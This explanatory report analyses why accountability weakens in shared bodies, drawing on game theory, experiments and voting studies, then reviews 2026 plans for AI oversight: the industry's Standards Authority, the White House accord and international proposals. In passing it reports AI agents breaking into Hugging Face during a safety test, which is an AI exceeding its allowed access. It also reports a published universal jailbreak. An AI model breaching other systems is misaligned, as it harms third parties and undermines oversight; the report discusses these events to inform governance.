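Suppose several agencies notice the same fault in a shared database. Any one of them could get it fixed by reporting it, but that takes a day of staff time, so each would rather leave it to another. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of problem as a game. Each of *n* members receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. A member who acts gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The members decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

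A member on its own would always act. With two or more members, acting is worthwhile only if the others are unlikely to. If all the members reason in the same way, they settle on a probability of acting that makes acting and abstaining equally attractive. Call the probability that a member abstains *q*. Acting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining is worth *b* unless all the *n* − 1 others also abstain, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). The two are equal when:

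*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The probability that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table compares this probability, when the cost is a fifth of the benefit, with the probability for a group of checkers who each do their job with probability 0.8 however many colleagues they have.

| Members | Chance that each acts in the dilemma | Chance that nobody acts in the dilemma | Chance that every independent checker fails |
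|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00032 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.18 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two calculations agree for two members but diverge widely as more are added, because members in the dilemma make less effort as others join, while the checkers' effort stays the same. The last column also assumes that the checkers fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that one shared fault stops all five, the risk of total failure is about 1%, roughly 30 times the figure in the table.

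The dilemma is a pessimistic model of a joint body. In laboratory experiments, people volunteer more often than the formula predicts, and *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome such problems are easy to find. Members of a real board can also talk to each other. If they agree that the county will report faults, the county has no reason to break the agreement, because it knows nobody else will report them.

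### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency to test how the number of bystanders affects whether people help (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. Then one of the speakers, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

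Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but a real victim might have been no worse off. If five students had each helped with probability 0.31, independently of one another, the chance of at least one helping would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The same calculation for two students, using their higher individual rate, gives 86%. On this assumption, a group would have been about as reliable as one person alone.

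Evidence from real incidents is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more bystanders were there. People in a street can see who is already helping and join in. A fault in a shared database is more like the experiment with separate rooms, because each agency sees it on its own screen and can't tell whether another has reported it. A shared list of reported faults would be an inexpensive way to let agencies check.

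### Handing the decision to someone else

Sharing a decision can also change whom people blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, which were worth money. The first student could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to the first and second students and 1 each to the other two. The first could also hand this choice to the second, who then had to decide. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, the first student could hand the choice to a computerised die instead of the second student.

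| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first student | Average points taken from the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first student chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first student delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first student left it to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating spared the first student more than two-thirds of the punishment. Students evidently expected this, because 56% delegated when the others could punish them, compared with 17% when punishment was impossible. In a ten-round version, students delegated more over time, but those affected by the decisions did not learn to punish delegation more.

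This is less damaging to the case for shared bodies than it looks, because the total punishment hardly changed. It was about 5.0 points when the first student made the unfair choice and 5.3 when the second did. The blame was shifted rather than diluted, and it went mostly to the second student, who could have prevented the outcome by choosing the fair split. With the die, about a quarter of the punishment disappeared because there was no second person to take it.

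Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which one player could take $10 from an intermediary who would otherwise have passed it on to a recipient. Observers punished this less than keeping $10 from the recipient directly, even though the recipient got nothing either way and the intermediary had nothing left to share. A powerful member of a joint body might escape blame in the same way by withholding money from the operator and letting it fail.

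Using a go-between can also backfire. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott, *Shifting blame?*, the first player made the decision but a spokesperson could announce it. When there was room to shift the blame, recipients punished both of them more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. Blame seems easier to shift by delegating a decision than by having someone else explain it.

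### When one member is enough to cause the harm

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied the reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, in which one member can cause the harm rather than prevent it. Participants could take €10 and let a healthy laboratory mouse die, or take nothing and save it. According to an earlier version by Falk and Szech (2017), laboratories would otherwise have gassed all these mice as surplus. Of the 252 participants, 124 each decided alone about one mouse. The others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one member took the money.

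Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone. They were more likely to do so if they thought their own choice would make no difference. All the mice in the group version died. Under the group rule, most of them would have died even if people's behaviour had not changed. If only 30% of people would take the money, about 6% of random groups of eight would contain nobody who would take it.

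The researchers found the same effect when participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The effect grew stronger when the same people repeated the experiment. In another version, group members chose one after another, and the first behaved much like someone deciding alone. If any member took the money, the whole group's donation was cancelled, and hardly anyone who chose after that gave.

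A shared database follows this rule for leaks, because one careless member can expose everyone's records. An official may see little point in being careful if 50 other agencies hold the same files. Giving each agency access only to the records it needs would limit what any one of them can leak and make its own care matter more.

### Whether voters can tell who is responsible

Many joint bodies answer, through several steps, to elected politicians. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, Powell and Whitten (1993) analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies and found that whether voters punish a government for a weak economy depends on "clarity of responsibility". A single party with a majority is easier to blame than a coalition that needs the consent of a second chamber.

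Later work has made this finding less certain. *Divided We Fall* (2009), a study of 17 parliamentary democracies, cites a judgement that the evidence from comparing election results is "fragile". It also finds that a fragmented opposition appears to protect a government about as much as unclear responsibility does, since a voter who knows whom to blame still needs a credible alternative. *Is It Still the Economy?* (Moreira, 2025) reports that voters who see the parties as far apart are less willing to punish their own party for a bad economy.

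Most of this research concerns power shared within one level of government. *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* (2022) also covered power shared between levels, as in a layered consortium. Both kinds of sharing affected how much voters' support for the governing parties depended on performance, and the effect varied between policy areas. This is some of the most direct evidence that sharing power between levels matters, though it concerns whole countries, not joint agencies.

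Voters rarely conclude that nobody is responsible. Hobolt (2012), in *Blaming Europe?*, reported a 2009 survey that asked 27,000 people in the European Union who was responsible for health care, the economy, immigration and interest rates. For each area, between 2% and 4% said nobody, and between 20% and 35% said that the EU and their national government were jointly responsible. *Who's in charge?* (2014) found that people's answers broadly followed the actual division of powers but depended more on whether they supported the EU.

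Voters have more difficulty acting on their judgement than forming it. In a summary of their book, Hobolt and Tilley explain that voters must first decide which level of government is responsible and then be able to vote against whoever runs it. At the EU level, governments, the Commission and the Parliament share power, and no party is clearly in charge. Hobolt found no evidence that voters rewarded or punished members of the European Parliament for results they attributed to the EU. When voters blamed the EU for poor results, they trusted its institutions less, which is a poor substitute for removing the people who made the mistake.

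### Whom politicians blame

Politicians who share power blame each other less than one might expect, given their obvious motive to do so. Hobolt examined all the speeches on the economy by the British, German and Irish heads of government from 2008 to 2012, and found that they very rarely blamed the EU. They spoke of responsibility shared by all of Europe, and claimed credit for successes themselves.

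Politicians were more direct about migration. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2020), in *Multilevel blame games*, collected 480 statements of blame published in nine European newspapers between 2010 and 2016. They compared three policies that differed in who carried them out.

| Policy | Who carries it out | Share of national governments' blame aimed at the EU level | Share of EU politicians' blame aimed at the EU level |
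|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | Frontex, an EU agency | 77% | 36% |
| Asylum | Member states | 20% | 7% |
| Welfare rights of EU citizens living in another member state | Nobody in particular | 87% | 4% |

Politicians preferred to blame the other level of government, but found this harder when their own level was visibly doing the work. For example, national governments mostly blamed one another over asylum. Where nobody had to carry out the policy, each level blamed the other almost every time. Naming an operator therefore makes it harder for everyone to shift blame, although the operator may receive more than it deserves. Frontex received much of the criticism over border control, even though host states instruct the teams in its joint operations.

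The way governments delegate also affects who gets blamed. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023), in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, compared newspaper coverage before and after two changes. In one, the European Central Bank took a larger part in rescuing indebted euro countries. The share of blame aimed at member states then fell from 62% to 34%, while the bank's share rose from 8% to 43%. The number of statements fell only from 112 to 89, so critics had mostly redirected their blame to the bank, which did have the power to decide.

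The pattern was different after the second change, when EU governments began to rely on the Libyan coast guard to stop migrants at sea. The number of statements blaming anyone fell from 164 to 59, so member states faced much less blame even though their share of it stayed roughly the same. Part of the fall may have come from the migration crisis becoming less acute, but the researchers point out that the debt crisis had also eased without a similar fall in criticism. They argue that governments should not hand work to independent or outside bodies without adding new ways to hold someone accountable.

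Their evidence comes from newspapers in a few northern and central European countries, where migrants do not land. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2024) later extended the work in *European Blame Games* to ten EU policy failures, including some in foreign and environmental policy. They again explained who gets the blame by how a policy is carried out, along with how it was made and the type of failure.

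### When more guards make a plant less safe

Adding people can do harm even when everyone knows who is in charge. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

Sagan's first reason is that a new guard can bring a new danger, such as a willingness to help thieves. If one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10% chance. The second reason is shirking, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take bigger risks, for example by storing more dangerous material at one site.

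In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real plant.

*Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, gives further reasons for caution. For example, guards in an expanded force may stop feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that the problems Bunn described had occurred at some American plants after regulators ordered more security. This shows that someone should work out what each additional guard is for. But as Bunn pointed out, and Sagan had accepted, it doesn't prove that extra guards bring no overall benefit.

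### What changes when a duty is written down

The guards are the closest of these examples to a joint public body, because they had assigned jobs and supervisors. The students in the experiments were mostly strangers with no duty to act and no superior to answer to afterwards. The findings about voters are also a poor guide to courts and auditors. A voter judges a government's whole record with one vote, whereas a court can order the documents on a single decision. The Swiss judges who convicted four Skyguide employees did not need the public to understand how the company worked.

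The volunteer's dilemma can show what a written duty might change. Suppose acting costs 2 and the benefit is 10, as in the earlier example, but an inspector fines any member who fails to act, even if another member does. A fine of 1 reduces the chance that nobody in a group of five acts from 13% to about 6%. If the fine is above 2, every member is better off acting whatever the others do, so the size of the group no longer matters.

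If members are penalised only when nobody has acted and the harm has happened, each member's penalty must be 10, not 1, to bring the chance of failure down to the same 6%. A higher penalty reduces the risk further but never removes it, because each member can still hope that another will act. In this model, regular inspection of what each member does is therefore more effective than heavy liability after a disaster. The inspector must know which member was supposed to do what, as Euratom and the IAEA do when they give each shared task to one inspector.

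A real agency may respond less neatly. If the fine comes out of a county's general budget, the official who skipped the check loses nothing. Members may also do the minimum that the inspector can measure. If every member has to repeat the same check, the body pays for five days of work when one might have been enough, so it should require repeat checks only for faults that would do serious harm if missed.

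## The AI companies' plan for a joint standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are rival AI developers, but they plan a joint body that would write safety standards for companies like themselves and certify auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, where "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

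The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. It can put a broker out of business, and a federal agency supervises how it uses that power. The Standards Authority would have no federal supervisor, and its founders have not set out what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

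### What the Standards Authority would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The public was worried about AI safety at the time, partly because OpenAI's AI agents had, during a safety test, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

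The body would have four main tasks, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. It would support outside testing of models before their release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors.

The working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, but some in the group doubt that it has the resources to test frontier models. The group has also not decided who can join. It does not expect the body to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, though the body could assess their models later if they reached a capability threshold, which the Standards Authority would set itself. The Authority could therefore become a layered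 consortium, in which three founders write rules that later members have to accept. Some in the industry fear that it would keep out competitors.

The group has considered Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for a senior post. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but either appointment would create a conflict of interest. A body that certifies auditors should not take advice from Barnes on whether METR qualifies.

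### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

The companies originally wanted the government involved. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces the idea of a federally supervised, FINRA-style body for AI from one of its own articles in April 2026 to a Google proposal in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version. Claims Journal (2026) described it as a board of independent technical experts, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

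Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release.

The proposal then stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had also advised President Trump against the industry's version. The three companies had asked for supervision, at least in July, and two other companies helped to stop it.

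### How FINRA works

With few exceptions, a firm that wants to sell shares or bonds to the American public must belong to FINRA. Suppose a member firm's broker tells pensioners that risky bonds are safe. FINRA's investigators can demand the firm's emails, and refusing to hand them over breaks FINRA's rules. A hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Expulsion is severe because the firm can no longer legally do that business.

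The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and can change them, and it can remove FINRA's officers. FINRA's members fund it, but public representatives outnumber industry ones on its board.

Most of the five questions about a joint body therefore have clear answers. The last, who answers to the injured, has a less satisfactory one. Courts generally protect FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work, so if it misses a fraud, the pensioners have to claim from the broker.

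### The constitutional challenge

FINRA is a private company that exercises powers usually held by government, and some brokers argue that this breaks the US constitution. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure. The court held that expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision was probably unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from doing so. It did not stop the proceedings or strike down FINRA's other powers.

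The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, sees "real appeal" in a FINRA for AI but thinks Congress could not simply copy FINRA. It points out that a private body that regulates horse racing has faced similar constitutional objections in court. Writing a test, inspecting a laboratory and punishing a company raise different constitutional problems, yet proposals for an AI body often combine all three under the label of self-regulation.

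The Standards Authority would probably avoid this problem, because a private body that cannot force anyone to join exercises no government power. But if Congress later let it block a model's release, the Alpine ruling suggests that a public agency would have to be able to review the decision before it took effect, much as good accountability requires.

### What the plan keeps and what it lacks

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
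|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly every firm selling securities to the public | Nobody, by law; membership rules undecided |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC approves them | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Inspection | Its own examiners can demand records | Certified auditors; its own role in testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
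| Public supervisor | The SEC | None planned |

The plan keeps FINRA's use of industry expertise and its standard-setting role, but lacks the compulsory membership that makes FINRA's penalties effective. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading, but an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. Banks and hospitals might refuse to buy from a company without a certified auditor, which would give the Authority some indirect power. However, without government supervision, the founders would risk an antitrust lawsuit if they agreed to shut out a competitor.

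Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's servers and the company tells nobody for a month. If the company had joined the Standards Authority, the Authority could say that it had missed the reporting deadline. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the incident is serious enough for the law to apply.

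### The White House accord of September 2026

While the three companies were working on their plan, the White House made a separate agreement with a larger group. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a federal body, were willing to sign a voluntary accord.

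Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises the accord's four layers: controls on the models, monitoring inside the company, independent audits and oversight by the board. The controls are meant to stop models from breaking into other computer systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start". The White House announced no means of enforcing it.

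Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failings, but a company that complains about another invites scrutiny of its own record. Each may therefore leave the job to another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories, which gives it a reason not to police them too hard.

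The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is following up the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the charter it adopted on 15 October gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

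The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
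- By 31 January 2027, "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The plan's deadlines come in an odd order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check, and it writes those standards itself. The Standards Authority may not exist by then, in which case it could not have certified the auditors. The plan also sets no deadline for an auditor to finish.

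### If a company misses a date

If one of the six has not hired an auditor by 31 December, several people and organisations could ask why, but their powers differ.

| Who | Can it question the company? | Can it impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own directors | Yes | Yes, including dismissing the chief executive |
| The task force | Yes, but the accord does not oblige the company to answer | Public criticism; the accord has no penalty |
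| The other five signatories | Informally | Public criticism |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Possibly, if the broken promise deceived consumers |
| A court | Only if someone brings a claim | Not for the missed date alone |

The White House also has informal power. Axios reported that fears about hacking pushed it into "improvised regulation" twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that ignored the task force might reasonably worry about its next release. But this power depends on what the president wants at the time. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, and Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

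Only the company's own directors clearly have the power to impose consequences. That may be enough at some companies. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls most of the votes, so an independent committee could criticise him but hardly remove him.

The accord consists of six separate promises, so no company that breaks its promise can plausibly blame another. This arrangement is not dilution as defined here, because each company can meet its own deadline and its chief executive answers to a board. Accountability is still weak because no one outside the company has a defined power to punish it. American fusion centres have a related gap because they have no standing inspector.

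### What outside testers can already do

Outsiders already test some models before release. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives two examples in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). In spring 2026, METR had access to unreleased models at four companies at once for a month. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch. The institute found and published a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

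A tester that depends on a company's invitation can therefore still find a serious flaw and tell the public, but it cannot make the company fix the flaw or delay the release. The company mostly makes that decision itself, sometimes under government pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It widened access in July, after the federal government signed off.

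Under the accord, progress reports on a company's controls go to a committee of the company's own board, whereas nuclear inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's Board, which can act on them.

### The companies' case: speed and expertise

Supporters of an industry body argue that AI changes faster than federal agencies can write rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that private laboratories recruit at market salaries, and that members' fees could pay for evaluators and equipment without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year. Hassabis also wanted industry money to pay for skilled people and computing power.

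Trump made a cruder version of the argument when he told reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, but METR, an outsider, has done it. The shortage of experts is a good reason for companies to pay for testing and lend their equipment, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as passing.

Some of the speed would also disappear if the body became more like FINRA, whose rules need the SEC's approval. Lawfare still favours a federally supervised organisation with binding rules that the government can approve or change. It cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress is slower.

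### Gadinis: independent standards and auditors

Gadinis distrusts both a government regulator and one run by the industry. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. A new AI regulator would therefore work for the president, who could dismiss its head at will.

A later report gives this objection some support. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. The same objection applies to FINRA, because the SEC, which supervises it, is one of the agencies that now answer to the president.

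Gadinis thinks the companies already have much of what they need, including published safety frameworks and committees that can stop a product. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. The companies lack independent auditors to check that they follow their procedures, and a written standard for those auditors to apply.

His model is accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years the profession ran it. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the board that wrote the standards separated from the industry, and its members became full-time and gave up their jobs with accounting firms. Since 2009 public regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to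 use the standards.

This is a good answer to who should write the tests, but it is less complete on enforcement. The accountants reformed their committee because the SEC had something they wanted, and governments require listed companies to publish audited accounts. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress also created a separate body in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. An AI standards board could have someone check its auditors from the start.

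### Who should pay for the standards

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point and concentrates on money, access and secrets. Two of the three experts who wrote it had advised federal agencies on AI.

When companies pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them. The article compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating three jobs: deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. Companies could pay for shared equipment, but only neutral funders should pay for writing the standards. The Standards Authority would not meet this condition if its founders paid for the standards.

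The article also warns that outsiders test models at a company's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A company that dislikes a review can choose not to invite the reviewer back. Guaranteed access would remove that threat. But a body with early access to every company's models would become a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish.

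OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards, but the EU and South Korea would not easily trust an American body funded by industry.

### The critics of self-regulation

Writing for Cato, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but sees unanswered questions. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it.

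Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought companies and politicians sometimes create a new body mainly to respond to public worry. The Standards Authority's founders could answer this by explaining what the forum could not do and which new power would fix that.

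OpenAI's recent history gives the critics a better argument. The New York Times reported that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pressed for faster testing. An internal safety team, the signatories' first promise, would not have helped much if executives could ignore it too.

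Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to produce its records and pay damages. Neither the task force nor the planned Standards Authority has comparable powers.

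## Proposals for an international AI oversight body

While the AI companies were planning their own Standards Authority, a group of governments asked the United Nations to consider a public body. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the two-page appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released the statement the next day with 21 countries listed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

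The signatories made a separate request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
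- UN member states should build on what exists and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Companies cannot make testing mandatory for themselves, so the signatories' legislatures would have to. They could start with models sold in their own countries. The request to the UN is much more cautious, because a government can explore an institution for years without creating one.

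The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government released the text. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the signatories are mainly customers. They can keep a model out of their own markets, but they cannot send an inspector into a data centre in Texas.

### The American-led plans

OpenAI had backed a different kind of body in May 2026, one that the United States would lead and China could join. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, described the idea to reporters hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by connecting the US Commerce Department's testing centre with the safety institutes that other governments were setting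 up. White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

Company heads took the idea to the G7 summit in France that June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes a lunch where Sam Altman of OpenAI sat next to Trump and spoke first. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

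Under the plan Altman set out in a Financial Times article in July, governments, independent experts and others would agree on standards, analyse what models can do, and give the countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises the plan.

Withholding technology could be an effective penalty against a country that depends on American models. It's less clear how it would work against OpenAI, which already has its own models. Altman wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories, but he left open how this would be enforced. Other countries also have reason to worry about who would withhold the technology. In June, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

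Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans that same summer. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for the United States to take the first step by setting up the FINRA-style body from which the companies' present plan developed. Most of its board would be independent, with experts such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

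Amodei's plan has stronger enforcement. The Decoder reported that he wants qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model or pull it from the market. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in the governance plan OpenAI published in June could not block anything. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) identifies this as the main disagreement among the three company heads.

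All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which state laws lead to a national standard and then to an American-led global framework. But a body can have international reach without international membership. If Kenya relies on an American agency's tests, the results affect Kenyans, who have no vote on what the agency tests for.

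### Paris, London and the G20

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, the day after the Dutch release. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same day that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators and publishes recommendations, but it cannot make countries follow them.

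On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). France, Britain and Japan took part this time. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did the American or Chinese governments.

The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to having a way to shut down models they control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

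The declaration also deals with harm that crosses borders, which the September call does not mention. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible and accountable for "large-scale damages", including damage in another country. They did not say which country's courts should hear a claim or who should pay. One of their stated reasons was to give AI companies legal certainty. A rule that made victims sue abroad could provide that certainty just as well as a rule that was generous to victims.

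Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach a wider agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

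None of these aims requires a new institution, and Burnham has not proposed one. He has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which was also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This would partly meet the September call's request for evaluation in every region.

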